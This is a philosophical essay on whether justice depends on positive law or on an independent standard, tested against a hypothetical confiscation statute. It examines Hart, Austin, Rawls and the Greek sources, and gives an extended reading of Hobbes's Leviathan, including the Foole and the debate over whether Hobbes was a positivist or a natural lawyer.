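# Whether Justice Is Fixed by Positive Law or by an Independent Standard

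## What it means for law to fix the content of justice

Philosophers and lawyers have disagreed since antiquity about whether justice depends on law. Some hold that lawmakers decide what justice requires, so people owe one another whatever the law in force demands, and where there is no law, nobody can act justly or unjustly. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, is the best-known defender of this view. Others, including the natural-law philosophers who follow Thomas Aquinas, hold that people can judge laws as well as each other by the standard of justice, and that a legislature can get justice wrong. Still others take a position in between, holding that lawmakers can settle some questions of justice but not others.

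Suppose a legislature passes a statute that confiscates the houses and shops of every member of a religious minority without compensation. The statute receives the majority the constitution requires, its wording is clear, and the government publishes it in advance. Officials take only what the statute covers, and they give a hearing to anyone who denies belonging to the minority.

The confiscation clearly leaves the families worse off, but it is harder to say whether the legislature has also done them an injustice. A person who thinks that law fixes justice can call the statute cruel, stupid and ruinous and still deny that it is unjust. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that people do not call every serious wrong "unjust". A man who treats his child with gross cruelty does something wicked, but it would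 be strange to call him unjust unless he had arbitrarily punished that child more harshly than the others for the same fault. Someone who calls the confiscation unjust is saying not only that it harmed the families but also that the legislature denied them something they had a claim to.

### What each person is due

The *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law that the emperor Justinian's jurists produced in the sixth century, defines justice as "a steady and enduring will to render unto everyone his right" (translation from *Hobbes on justice*, a 2010 Pomona College course handout). More briefly, justice is giving each their due. Almost everyone in this debate accepts this formula, which suggests that it commits them to little.

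If a person owns only what the law in force assigns them, then the shops belong to the treasury from the day the statute takes effect, and the official who hands over the keys is giving each their due. If the families had a claim to the shops that did not come from any statute, the same official is withholding what is due to them. Both readings fit the formula, because it does not specify what makes a thing someone's due. Hobbes started by asking how anyone came to call a thing his own rather than another man's, and answered that this came from consent, not nature. The medieval theologians Bonaventure and Aquinas answered differently. Both held that a person in desperate need may take what he needs from another's property, and Aquinas added that strictly speaking this is not theft. For them, need can change what is due regardless of who holds legal title.

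The other traditional precept, "treat like cases alike", has the same problem. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so *Justice and Morality* calls the precept "an empty form" until someone supplies the differences that matter. In sentencing murderers, for example, sanity matters and hair colour does not. Hart noticed that when the question is whether officials have applied a law justly, the law itself supplies the relevant differences, which explains much of the appeal of tying justice to law. The officials in the example treat alike everyone the statute classes as alike, and in that sense they administer it justly. But when the question is whether the statute is just, its own classification is in dispute and can't be used to settle the matter. Hart's example was a law that kept Black people out of public parks. He saw no absurdity in saying that the law was unjust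 but that courts had administered it justly, convicting only people who had broken it and only after a fair trial.

### Three claims about law and justice

Positive law is law that people have made, including statutes, decrees, judicial decisions and enforced custom. An independent standard is a measure of justice whose content does not depend on what any lawmaker has decided. Such a standard need not be obvious, and people need not all agree about it.

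People who say that justice depends on law may mean several things. One is the constitutive claim, that law makes things just or unjust. On this claim, an official who emptied a family's shop the day before the confiscation statute took effect would have robbed them. If the same official emptied it the day after, he would do nothing unjust, and the family would act unjustly if it hid its silver.

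The evidential claim is that law is good evidence of what is just, though it can be wrong. Someone might reason that several hundred legislators debated a statute for months, and that statutes which survive such debate are usually fair. This reasoning assumes that legislators can be right or wrong about what is fair, so anyone who makes the evidential claim assumes an independent standard. If a minority had no votes and no seats, the statute is poor evidence of what its members are due. Those facts don't weaken the constitutive claim unless its defender includes fair representation in the definition of law.

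The practical claim is that law should guide conduct even where it may be mistaken about justice. A clerk in the land registry may be convinced that the confiscation is unjust but record the transfers anyway, because he thinks a country where each clerk applies only the statutes he approves of would be worse for everyone, including the minority. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) quotes a general rule of this kind from Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian reformer: "to obey punctually; to censure freely". Censuring a law freely requires some standard other than the law, so Bentham's rule combines the practical claim with a denial of the constitutive one. But Bentham, who had watched the French Revolution with some anxiety, allowed that a law's commands might become so evil that people would have to face the question of resistance.

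Someone can also accept the constitutive claim but reject the practical one, though this is less common. A neighbour might concede that the silver now belongs to the treasury and that hiding it is unjust, but hide it anyway because she ranks mercy or friendship above justice. Someone who thinks that most statutes are fair, and so accepts the evidential claim, may still refuse to obey this statute.

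### Why legal positivism leaves the question open

Legal positivism may seem to support the constitutive claim, but it is a view about law and not about justice. It holds that what counts as law depends on social facts and not on moral merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the main versions of those facts. For Bentham and for John Austin, the English jurist who popularised his account, a society's laws are general commands backed by threats and issued by a person or body that most people obey and that obeys nobody else. Legal philosophers have largely abandoned that picture. Hart replaced it with the "rule of recognition", a custom among officials. On his view, a society's law is whatever meets the tests that its judges and other officials actually use to decide what binds them. The confiscation statute is law on either account, but neither has any bearing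 on whether it is just.

Austin's *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) contains a line that positivists still quote: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." He was attacking William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, who had written that human laws contrary to God's law are invalid. Austin replied that courts enforce pernicious laws all the time. If he were tried for a harmless act that the sovereign had made a capital crime, and pleaded the law of God, the court would "demonstrate the inconclusiveness of my reasoning by hanging me up". He thought slavery pernicious, but found it absurd to deny that slave-owners had a legal right to their slaves' labour, since positive law in almost every nation had given them one. The hanging example proves less than Austin wanted, because a follower of Blackstone can agree that the court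 would hang him and deny that this shows he had any obligation to obey. Still, it shows that Austin took a legal right to be a fact about what courts enforce, which he could report while condemning it.

Bentham distinguished what the law is from what it ought to be because confusing them produces opposite mistakes. As Hart describes them, an anarchist argues that a rule ought not to be law, so it is not law and he may disregard it. A reactionary argues that a rule is the law, so it is what it ought to be, which shuts off criticism before it starts. Critics tend to attribute the reactionary's inference to positivists, who have consistently rejected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no legal positivist argues that a law's validity within a legal system shows that subjects should obey it or judges apply it, and a legal positivist can consistently believe in a universal,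 objective morality grounded in human nature. Positivism about justice would be the separate doctrine that moral norms themselves hold only if they have a source in someone's commands or customs.

Austin complicates this tidy picture, because a few pages after separating law from merit he wrote that "law is itself the standard of justice". In a long note on Hobbes's statement that no law can be unjust, Austin explained what he had in mind. "Just" always means "in accordance with some law that the speaker has in view". Measured against positive law, no positive law is unjust, since that would be measuring a thing by itself, and he read Hobbes as stating this truism in unguarded terms. Measured against the law of God, which Austin thought people could discover by asking what is generally useful, a positive law may be thoroughly unjust. So the confiscation is legally just and, very probably,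 unjust by what he called the ultimate test. This rescues the constitutive claim by making it trivial, since every rule is a standard of conformity to itself, the rules of a criminal gang included. The claim is interesting only if there is no further measure to appeal to, and Austin believed there was one. (His further measure is itself a lawgiver's command, though no human lawgiver's, so he is an awkward ally for anyone who thinks that justice depends on nobody's will.)

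The view someone takes of law and the view they take of justice can therefore vary separately, which gives four combinations. Applied to the confiscation, they come out like this:

| | Law fixes what is just | Justice is an independent standard |
|---|---|---|
| Social facts alone determine what is law | The statute is law, so the confiscation is just. | The statute is law, and it is unjust. |
| Merit helps determine what is law | If the statute has the required merit it is law, and the confiscation is just. | The statute is unjust, and for that reason it is not valid law. |

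Hart and Bentham belong at the top right, as does Austin when he speaks of the ultimate test. Bentham's reactionary is at the top left. At the bottom right is the strong form of natural law that *Justice and Morality* associates with the tradition of Aquinas, on which an unjust law is no law. The bottom left position is circular if justice is the merit that makes a statute law, because the position also holds that law makes things just. Austin made the same complaint about the Roman jurists who derived law from justice, saying they had made law "the child of its own offspring". The position avoids this circularity only if the merit is something else, such as a statute's capacity to keep the peace.

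The top-right position is the most popular of the four among analytic philosophers of law. It seems to let a positivist judge simply say that a law is valid but too unjust to apply. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, objects that if the matter were that simple, there would be no puzzle about unjust law and all philosophers of law would be positivists. His objection concerns what judges should do with wicked laws, a question to which Hart had his own answer, and it does not support the constitutive claim.

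### Procedures that find justice and procedures that make it

A defender of the constitutive claim needs to explain how a vote could make a thing just. The American philosopher John Rawls developed the most useful tools for this, though for another purpose. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

Several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. They let one person cut the cake and take the last piece. He cuts equally because that gets him the largest share he can hope for. The people could state the standard for the right result before they chose a method, and the method they chose is sure to meet it. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice and thought it rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

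A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, because the right outcome is defined independently of the procedure but no rules of evidence guarantee it. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. Yet it can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man, and people call this a miscarriage of justice even though nobody was at fault.

If people make a series of bets voluntarily, at fair odds and without cheating, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. No independent standard determines the fair distribution beforehand. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, and he added that the players must actually have placed the bets. Almost any distribution could have resulted from fair gambling, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

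According to the constitutive claim, legislation determines what is just, as fair betting determines which distribution of winnings is fair. According to the evidential claim, legislation is evidence of what is just, as a trial's verdict is evidence of guilt. Perfect agreement between law and justice would not by itself establish the constitutive claim. If a legislature never made a mistake about justice, all its laws would be just, but its votes would not make them just, in the same way that cutting a cake equally does not make equal shares fair.

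Legislation may sometimes be like fair betting, but the comparison does not help the legislature that took the shops. The result of the betting is fair only because the odds were fair and the players joined freely, and the bets did not create those conditions. Rawls was explicit that his own use of pure procedure, for the distribution of income and wealth, works only against the background of a just constitution and just economic and social institutions. So even the kind of case most favourable to the constitutive claim depends on a standard that the procedure did not create. To remove that standard too, one has to say that a legislature's decision settles what is just however the legislature got its power.

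### The Greek versions

The view that law fixes what is just dates back at least to Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, where Socrates tells the sophist Hippias that the lawful and the just are the same thing. On this account, laws are covenants in which the citizens have set down what they must do and avoid, and whoever keeps them acts justly. Hippias objects that the people who pass laws often reject and amend them. Socrates answers that cities that go to war often make peace again, and nobody thinks less of the soldiers for having fought.

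This is a good reply to the suggestion that obedience is pointless, but it does little to show that the lawful and the just are identical. If the legislature repeals the confiscation next year, the comparison with a soldier's good conduct in a finished war doesn't help us decide whether the families were wronged in the meantime. Most of what Socrates says next also concerns the practical claim. He says that cities whose citizens obey the laws are happier in peace and stronger in war, and that people trust a law-abiding man with their money and their children. Then he brings in unwritten laws, which are the same in every country and which Hippias agrees the gods must have made. Including these laws makes "the lawful is the just" much easier to defend, because a statute can now comply with the city's law and still break the gods'. *Justice and Morality* describes equating justice with conformity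 to law as an error "unless 'law' is given some specially wide meaning", as Socrates gives it here.

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus gives a hostile version of the view that law fixes justice. He says that justice is the advantage of the stronger, since each ruling group, whether democratic or tyrannical, makes laws in its own interest and tells its subjects that obeying them is just. Socrates gets him to admit that rulers make mistakes, so subjects who obey will sometimes act against the rulers' advantage. Obeying the law and serving the stronger can therefore conflict, though Thrasymachus had defined justice as both. Cleitophon, a bystander, suggests that justice is whatever the stronger believes to be to his advantage. This would have left Thrasymachus with something close to the constitutive claim, on which a ruler's command makes an act just whether or not it serves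 him. Thrasymachus rejects the suggestion and says instead that a ruler, strictly speaking, never errs.

Aristotle wrote in *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that political justice is partly natural and partly legal. Natural justice has the same force everywhere and does not depend on what people think. Legal justice covers matters that are indifferent until someone lays down a rule, such as whether a prisoner's ransom is one mina (a sum of silver) or whether the sacrifice is a goat or two sheep. Some people, he noted, thought all justice was legal. Their reason, which was close to Hippias's observation, was that fire burns the same way in Greece and in Persia, while what people recognise as just keeps changing. Aristotle goes on, in a passage quoted in *Aristotle and Natural Law* (Burns, 1998), to deny that this is true as they put it.

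On his division, the constitutive claim is correct about goats and ransoms. It is also correct about the confiscation only if it did not matter, before any legislature acted, who had the houses and the shops. Hobbes came close to saying this, since he thought that nobody owned anything without a state to enforce ownership.

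## Hobbes: no justice or injustice without a commonwealth

Hobbes gave this view its most careful defence in *Leviathan* (1651). He had lived through the English Civil War, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, convinced him that almost any government was better than a civil war. He asked how people would live with no common power over them, in what he called "the condition of mere nature" and later writers call the state of nature. He thought that kings are always in this condition toward one another and that subjects fall into it when a civil war breaks out, though he did not believe that the whole world had ever lived this way at once.

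### From the right to everything to the first injustice

In chapter 13, Hobbes argues that the state of nature is a state of war. People are roughly equal, in that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is safe and everybody has a reason to strike first. By "war" he means any period in which people know that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than one shower. He concludes that "the notions of right and wrong, justice and injustice, have there no place."

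Hobbes's argument that nothing is unjust without a commonwealth comes in the next two chapters, and it depends on what a right is and how people give one up. Here he seems to infer the claim from how badly people would behave, but that would be a poor inference, since murder could be common and still be unjust.

The right of nature, in chapter 14, is each person's liberty to do whatever he judges will best preserve his life. Almost anything might help with that, so everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". This right is only a liberty, so it puts no duty on anyone else. If two people in the state of nature want the same field, each has a right to it and neither has a duty to keep off it. If one drives the other away, he takes nothing that belonged to the other.

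Hobbes thinks reason shows people a way out. A law of nature, in his sense, is a rule discovered by reason that forbids people to destroy their lives or throw away the means of preserving them. The first such law tells them to seek peace wherever they can hope for it, and the second tells them to lay down their right to everything if others will do the same. Someone who lays down a right only stands out of the other person's way, because the other already had a right to the thing. But from then on he has a duty not to interfere, and interfering would be an injustice. Hobbes compares this injustice to contradicting oneself in a debate, because the person voluntarily undoes what he voluntarily did.

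In Chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes defines injustice as "the not performance of covenant" and says that whatever is not unjust is just. The rest of his argument depends on this definition. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party trusts the other to perform later. This makes injustice much narrower than in ordinary usage. Hobbes denies, for example, that it is unjust to sell something for more than one paid, or to give a man more than he merits. Cruelty, arrogance and ingratitude each break a law of nature, but they are not injustices when the person has promised nothing.

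Hobbes argues that justice needs a state as well as covenants, because people without a state can make promises but cannot rely on them. Suppose two households agree to guard each other's sheep on alternate nights. The household that guards first has no assurance that the other will take its turn, and in Hobbes's words a person who performs first in such conditions "does but betray himself to his enemy". He concludes in chapter 14 that if neither side has yet performed, and there is no power to compel them, the covenant is void upon "any reasonable suspicion". In chapter 15 he adds that only a coercive power can remove the fear that the other side will not perform, by threatening a punishment that outweighs anything a person could gain from breaking his word.

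The same power creates property. Before that power exists, a thing is a man's only for as long as he can keep it. Hobbes argues from the traditional formula that justice is giving each his own. He reasons that without a commonwealth (his word for a political society under a sovereign), no one has anything of his own that others could withhold, so nothing is unjust.

One step is still missing. Hobbes defines injustice in chapter 15 as breaking a covenant, but in chapter 13 he had written "where no law, no injustice", and the two are not obviously the same thing. Hobbes joins them in chapter 26. Every subject has covenanted to obey the civil law, so to break any law is to break that covenant. If a family hides its silver from the officials who come to confiscate it, it acts unjustly because it has gone back on its word, and this would be so whatever the statute required. This gives the constitutive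 claim a particular shape. For Hobbes, law makes things just or unjust only because people have promised to treat it as doing so, and he needs the promise to bind them before any law does. (Whether that makes the argument circular belongs with the question of why laws bind at all.)

### Why the sovereign cannot wrong a subject

In the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people set up a commonwealth when each promises every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, and to authorise whatever that man or assembly does. He concludes from the form of this promise that sovereigns can never be unjust to their subjects.

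One argument is that the sovereign has no covenant to break, because the subjects covenant with one another and not with him. Hobbes says in chapter 18 that the sovereign could not have made a covenant with the people as a whole, because until they have a sovereign they are only a crowd. A separate covenant with each of them would not help either, since nobody could judge whether he had kept it. This argument fits a conqueror less well than a sovereign whom people have chosen, because a conquered people promise obedience to the victor himself in return for their lives, which looks like a two-sided bargain.

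Hobbes's other argument, which he applies to both kinds of sovereign, is that each subject, by authorising the sovereign, has made himself the author of everything the sovereign does. A subject who complains that the sovereign has injured him is therefore complaining of his own act, and nobody can injure himself. This also holds for people who voted against the sovereign, because by joining the assembly they agreed to accept the majority's decision. Anyone who stayed away remains in the condition of war, where any man may destroy him without injustice. On this account, the families who lose their shops either authored the confiscation or have no claim against anybody.

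In chapter 21, Hobbes tests this on one of the hardest biblical cases for his view. King David slept with Bathsheba, the wife of his soldier Uriah, and then arranged for Uriah to die in battle. Hobbes agrees that the killing was against the law of nature and contrary to equity. But he holds that it injured God, whose subject David was, and not Uriah, who had himself given David the right to do as he pleased. He cites David's words of repentance, "To thee only have I sinned". This reading is selective, because in the same story the prophet Nathan leads David to repent by telling him of a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb. David responds that the rich man must repay the poor man fourfold, which implies that the poor man was wronged.

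Hobbes relies on a distinction between damage and injury. In his example in chapter 15, a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger. If the servant keeps the money, the stranger suffers the damage, but the servant had promised him nothing, so the injury is to the master. Hobbes extends this to crime. A creditor may forgive a debt, but the victim of a robbery can't forgive the robbery, because robbery is an injury to the commonwealth. The victim suffers damage but is not, strictly, the injured party. This makes Hobbes's refusal to count Uriah as wronged less surprising.

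Hobbes holds in chapter 14 that subjects who authorise a sovereign keep the right to resist an attack on their lives, because no one can covenant that right away. He points out that armed guards take criminals to execution even though the criminals consented to the law. Someone in Uriah's position who fled would do no injustice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism" because of passages like this.

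Hobbes's account of authorisation raises a further difficulty. He wanted to reassure Christian readers that God would not blame them for sins their sovereign commanded, so he wrote that an act done in mere obedience belongs to the sovereign and not to the subject. But if the subject is the author of all the sovereign's acts, that act should be the subject's too. One solution, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to deny that authorising an act in Hobbes's sense makes one responsible for it. On that reading, subjects have agreed not to treat the harms the sovereign does them as "actionable injustices". This is more believable than Hobbes's official argument, but it proves less. Patients who sign away the right to sue a surgeon have no case if the operation goes wrong, but the surgeon may still have wronged them.

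Johan Olsthoorn's book *Hobbes on Justice* (2024) calls Hobbes's whole theory of justice a "civil theodicy". A theodicy defends God's justice in the face of evil, and Olsthoorn argues that Hobbes set out to do the same for rulers, clearing them of injustice "no matter how horrid their rule". In a later chapter, *Justice, gratitude, and trust in Leviathan* (2026), he finds the same purpose in Hobbes's account of merit. If people deserved offices, honours or property before the law assigned them, they could complain of getting less than they deserved. Hobbes preempts this complaint by arguing that merit comes from the laws that distribute these things, so nobody can receive less from the sovereign than they are due. Subjects even owe the sovereign gratitude for what they get. Olsthoorn says this removed "a major source of civic grievances".

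### Bad laws that are not unjust

In chapter 30, while explaining how sovereigns should make good laws, Hobbes writes that "no law can be unjust". He defines a good law as one that the people's good requires and that they can understand. He compares laws to hedges, which are meant to keep travellers on the road, not to stop them, and he calls some unnecessary laws traps for money. He considers a law bad if it benefits the ruler but the people do not need it, and he thinks a ruler who disagrees misunderstands his own interest, because weak subjects make a weak sovereign.

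Hobbes supports the claim by comparing laws to the rules of a game, which are unjust to none of the players if they all agree on them. Rawls's gamblers needed fair odds and had to join freely, but Hobbes requires only agreement, even if people give it out of fear. If one player has a knife, and the others accept his rule that he wins every tie, most people would say that the rule is unfair to them and that they agreed to it only because of the knife. Hobbes would reply that every commonwealth rests on fear, either of a conqueror or of one's neighbours, so if fear made promises invalid, no law would be binding. This is a good reason not to treat all such promises as invalid, but a weaker reason to think that they settle what is just.

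Hobbes holds in chapter 24 that a subject's property right excludes other subjects but not the sovereign, so the families whose shops the statute confiscated had no claim against the legislature. Under chapter 21, they could have sued if the treasury had claimed the shops under an earlier law, but not when the sovereign takes them by virtue of its power. Hobbes also says in chapter 24 that sovereigns who order things out of passion and against their own consciences commit a breach of trust and break the law of nature. If the legislature acted from hatred of the minority, he would condemn it but deny that it acted unjustly.

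He had another word for such cases. Sovereigns, he writes in chapter 18, may commit "iniquity, but not injustice or injury in the proper signification". Together with equity, which is a law of nature in its own right, this gives three kinds of wrong:

| Word | What the wrongdoer breaks | Can a sovereign do it to a subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Injustice | A covenant; inside a commonwealth this covers every civil law | No |
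| Iniquity | Any law of nature | Yes |
| Inequity | The law of nature that whoever judges between people must deal equally with them | Yes |

Hobbes separates the last two less neatly than the table does. In chapter 15 he lists "iniquity" next to "acception of persons", his phrase for a judge's favouritism, as if they were separate faults. But when he discusses David, he treats the breach of equity as an instance of iniquity. Corbin (2022) complains in *Equity and Inequity in Thomas Hobbes’s Dialogue* that Hobbes puts much weight on equity but never discusses it at length in his main works.

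Hobbes separates injustice more firmly from the other two. He can say that the legislature did something wicked and partial, which God will punish. But he won't say that it owed the families anything, and that is the part of the complaint they would most want to make.

Some subordinate officials do owe subjects justice. Hobbes writes in chapter 26 that if a judge departs from the law in deciding a case, his sentence is his own and not his sovereign's, "and an unjust one". Hobbes can therefore explain most everyday complaints of injustice against the state, which concern officials who misapply the rules.

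### Debts older than the state

Hobbes says that nothing is unjust where there is no commonwealth. His own examples make this hard to maintain.

Suppose two strangers in the state of nature agree that one will hand over a cow today and the other a sack of grain next month, and the first man delivers the cow. Hobbes treats covenants of mutual trust as void because whoever performs first exposes himself to the other's bad faith. Here the first man has already taken that risk, and the second, who has the cow, runs no such risk by delivering the grain. Hobbes writes in chapter 14 that someone who performs first merits the other's performance and "hath it as due". If the second man keeps the grain, he withholds what is due and breaks a valid covenant, so he is unjust by the definition in chapter 15, even though there is no sovereign.

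Ransoms work the same way. A prisoner in the state of nature who promises money to an enemy in exchange for his life must pay it, according to Hobbes, because he has already received his side of the bargain. Fear does not cancel the promise, since fear of death is the motive for most of the covenants that matter to him. He goes on to apply this inside the commonwealth. If a thief forces me to promise him money, I must pay "till the civil law discharge me". The word "till" is awkward for the constitutive claim. It implies that the obligation already exists and that law may afterwards remove it. (Most readers will find the example odd for another reason, which is that they don't think they owe a robber anything. They probably think so because the robber had no right to threaten them, and Hobbes has no room for that thought about the state of nature.)

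Hobbes can't easily give up these cases. When a conqueror spares people who promise to obey him, they make that promise in the state of nature, offering obedience as a ransom for their lives. If such promises did not bind, no government that began in conquest would have any subjects, and Hobbes knew that most governments had begun that way.

The covenants Hobbes does void raise a smaller difficulty. In chapter 14 he says that fear cancels a covenant only if it comes from some fact or sign that appears after the parties have agreed, because whatever failed to stop a man from promising can't excuse him from performing. Two households that knew they had no police when they agreed could not later use that as an excuse. In chapter 15, though, he writes as if covenants of mutual trust were invalid throughout the state of nature. His argument for the commonwealth depends on this broader claim, which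 the reasoning in chapter 14 does not support.

Scholars have proposed several repairs, three of which Olsthoorn discusses in *On Michael Byron*, a response to Byron's book on *Leviathan*. Byron distinguishes two states of nature. In one, God does not rule, the laws of nature are only good advice, and nothing is just or unjust. In the other, people have submitted to God, the laws of nature are real laws, and acts can be unjust without any human government. Olsthoorn replies that Hobbes never mentions two states of nature, and that Hobbes locates God's legislation in Scripture, which in *Leviathan* binds most people only when a sovereign makes it binding.

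David Gauthier suggested that the laws of nature hold in the state of nature but nobody can break them there, because the first of them allows people to use every means of war when they cannot get peace. This seems to imply that everything people do in war is just, since it is all within their rights and Hobbes holds that whatever is not unjust is just. But Hobbes says in chapter 13 that neither "just" nor "unjust" applies in war, though he slips in chapter 17 and writes that kingdoms which enlarge their dominions by force, when they have no other security, do so "justly".

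Olsthoorn prefers a passage from the 1668 Latin version of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that breaking the law of nature is iniquitous, that breaking the civil law is unjust, and that nothing was just or unjust before the commonwealth. Olsthoorn also quotes a note from *De Cive*, an earlier book, in which Hobbes allows that people in the state of nature can sin against God but says that injustice against men "presupposes Human Laws". On this usage, the man who keeps the cow and the grain is iniquitous but not unjust, which is consistent with the thesis.

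However, if "unjust" simply means "contrary to civil law", the claim that there is no injustice without civil law needs no argument from rights, covenants and fear. Hobbes's conclusion survives, but only as the truism that Austin later took it for. Defining injustice in terms of covenants made the thesis interesting, but that definition also allows the cow and the ransom as counterexamples.

The hard cases are compatible with a more modest version of Hobbes's thesis. A covenant binds only the people who made it, so the man who sold the cow has a claim to the grain against the buyer, but everyone else remains free to take it from him. Property in the ordinary sense is a claim against everyone, including strangers who have promised nothing, and Hobbes argues plausibly that private bargains alone can't create such claims. His premises therefore allow some justice between particular people before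 the state exists, but no claim that would protect a family's shop against everyone. Deriving that claim from nature requires rejecting his starting point, the right of everyone to everything.

### The Foole

The best-known objection to Hobbes's view of justice comes from his own character, the Foole. Although the Foole "hath said in his heart, there is no such thing as justice", he goes on to admit that people make covenants and that breaking one may be called injustice. He asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain is large enough to put a man beyond anyone's power to punish him. For example, if a prince could safely kill his father and take the throne, the Foole asks why doing so would be against reason, even if it is called unjust.

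Hobbes replies that a choice is reasonable or not according to what the person could foresee, so a traitor who gets away with it by luck has still chosen badly. He adds that nobody can survive in a condition of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him. Others will accept him or keep him as an ally only by mistake, and he can't sensibly count on their mistakes. Trying to seize a throne is also unreasonable, because the usurper will probably fail, and if he succeeded, others would learn from his success to do the same to him.

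Hobbes's reply to the Foole is weakest where it assumes that the Foole "declares" his view. A sensible Foole would keep his view to himself, keep faith whenever anyone was watching, and break it once, for a large gain, when nobody could find out. Hobbes says that such a man depends on other people's errors, which he could not foresee, but it is easy to foresee that people will not know what happens in private. The reply is a shrewd warning about how often clever traitors overrate their chances, but it does not show that breaking faith is always against a person's interest. Hobbes needed that stronger claim because he wanted justice to be a law of nature.

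According to *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the Foole's mistake is easy to identify in civil society, where an effective sovereign will punish him, but much harder to identify in the state of nature. Gauthier tries to show on Hobbes's behalf that the Foole reasons badly even there. An older article, *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, suggests that the exchange has attracted so much comment because the Foole, if he is a straw man, is one who resembles Hobbes, since he argues from self-interest just as Hobbes does.

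Hobbes's exchange with the Foole bears on whether justice depends on law mainly because it is set in a condition of war, where there is no common power. Hobbes discusses whether one of several allies in that condition should keep his covenants with the rest. Neither he nor the Foole objects that there would be no covenants to keep, or no injustice in breaking them. Hobbes expressly limits the question to cases where one party has already performed or where some power can compel performance, and the first kind of case does not require a sovereign.

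Eggers's *On Arash Abizadeh* reports that Abizadeh separates the two issues by treating Hobbes's laws of nature and his theory of contractual agreements as largely independent of each other. If so, the laws of nature concern what is good for people, and covenants determine what they owe. The Foole's question would then be about what is good for him, so he could win the argument and still owe the grain.

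### Positivist or natural lawyer

Hobbes's other readers have mostly argued about his theory of law, and for a long time most of them took him to be the founder of legal positivism. This reading has support in chapter 26, where he defines law as a command, names the sovereign as the only legislator, and says that even ancient custom is law only because the sovereign consents to it by staying silent. *On Thomas Hobbes's Fallible Natural Law Theory* (Cuffaro, 2011) quotes Jean Hampton as a representative of this reading. She wrote that on Hobbes's view a rule is law if and only if the sovereign has commanded it, "no matter how unjust it seems".

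Opponents of this reading, notably Mark Murphy and S. A. Lloyd, put more weight on the laws of nature. Hobbes calls these laws "immutable and eternal" in chapter 15, and says that iniquity, arrogance and the rest can never become lawful. But he adds that people are always bound to want these laws to take effect and only sometimes bound to act on them, since someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself prey to others. Both sides cite in their support his statement in chapter 26 that natural and civil law "contain each other and are of equal extent".

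Hobbes argues that the law of nature and the civil law contain each other. Before there is a commonwealth, the laws of nature are only qualities that incline people to peace, not laws in the proper sense. Once there is one, the sovereign commands people to observe them, and they become part of the civil law. The law of nature also includes obeying the civil law, because subjects have covenanted to obey it and keeping covenants is a law of nature.

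Positivists take this to mean that natural law has no legal force until the sovereign gives it some, and that it then mainly requires people to obey the sovereign. Cuffaro argues that making a rule binding is different from being its author, and that the rules of peace and fair dealing exist "with or without the sovereign". He also points to Hobbes's definition of law as a command to someone "formerly obliged" to obey. Hobbes allows subjects to refuse an order to kill themselves, so perhaps such an order was never law. But Cuffaro acknowledges that "formerly" suggests a general obligation that people took on beforehand, not one they may reconsider with each order.

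He also concedes that the sovereign alone interprets both kinds of law, and could easily present almost any command as something the subjects had agreed to. He answers that the laws of nature must always remain unwritten and that judges must take them into account, which he argues makes occasional abuses possible but permanent and systematic ones almost impossible. But the legislature in the confiscation case could appoint judges who think the statute is consistent with equity, and on Hobbes's theory nobody would have the standing to correct them.

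*Hobbes's self-effacing natural law theory* (Lloyd 2001) fits neither camp. Lloyd calls Hobbes's natural law "self-effacing" because it requires people to follow the civil law rather than their own view of what natural law requires. In a later book, she derived the laws of nature from a principle of reciprocity, which holds that doing what one condemns in another is contrary to reason. A review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, objects that she was wrong to present this principle as a constraint on reason itself. *Hobbes’s third jurisprudence* (Nelson 2020) calls Hobbes a legal pragmatist for whom law is an instrument for keeping life predictable. Nelson admits that Hobbes both affirms and denies that a sovereign can fail to do justice, and that every reading has to set aside some of what Hobbes says.

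A related dispute, about equity, bears more directly on justice. Larry May argued in *Limiting Leviathan* that equity matters more to Hobbes than justice does, and that it restricts what a sovereign "can legitimately do" (quoted in *Larry May's Limiting Leviathan*, 2014). Sorell, in *Law and equity in Hobbes*, replies that Hobbes was not a covert liberal and that equity depends on justice, because there can be no authoritative judging until people are keeping the covenant that set up the judge. Arvan objects that Hobbes's theory of reasons is instrumental, so anyone who wants to limit the sovereign must show that restraint serves the sovereign's own ends. In Arvan's view, neither Hobbes nor May has shown this. Hoye (2024), however, argues in *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan* that Hobbes was deeply concerned with the character of rulers and wanted them to aim at "natural justice",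 because vicious rulers bring on the civil wars that destroy them. Hoye presents this as a minority view, but chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, with its advice about needless laws and weak subjects, gives it some support.

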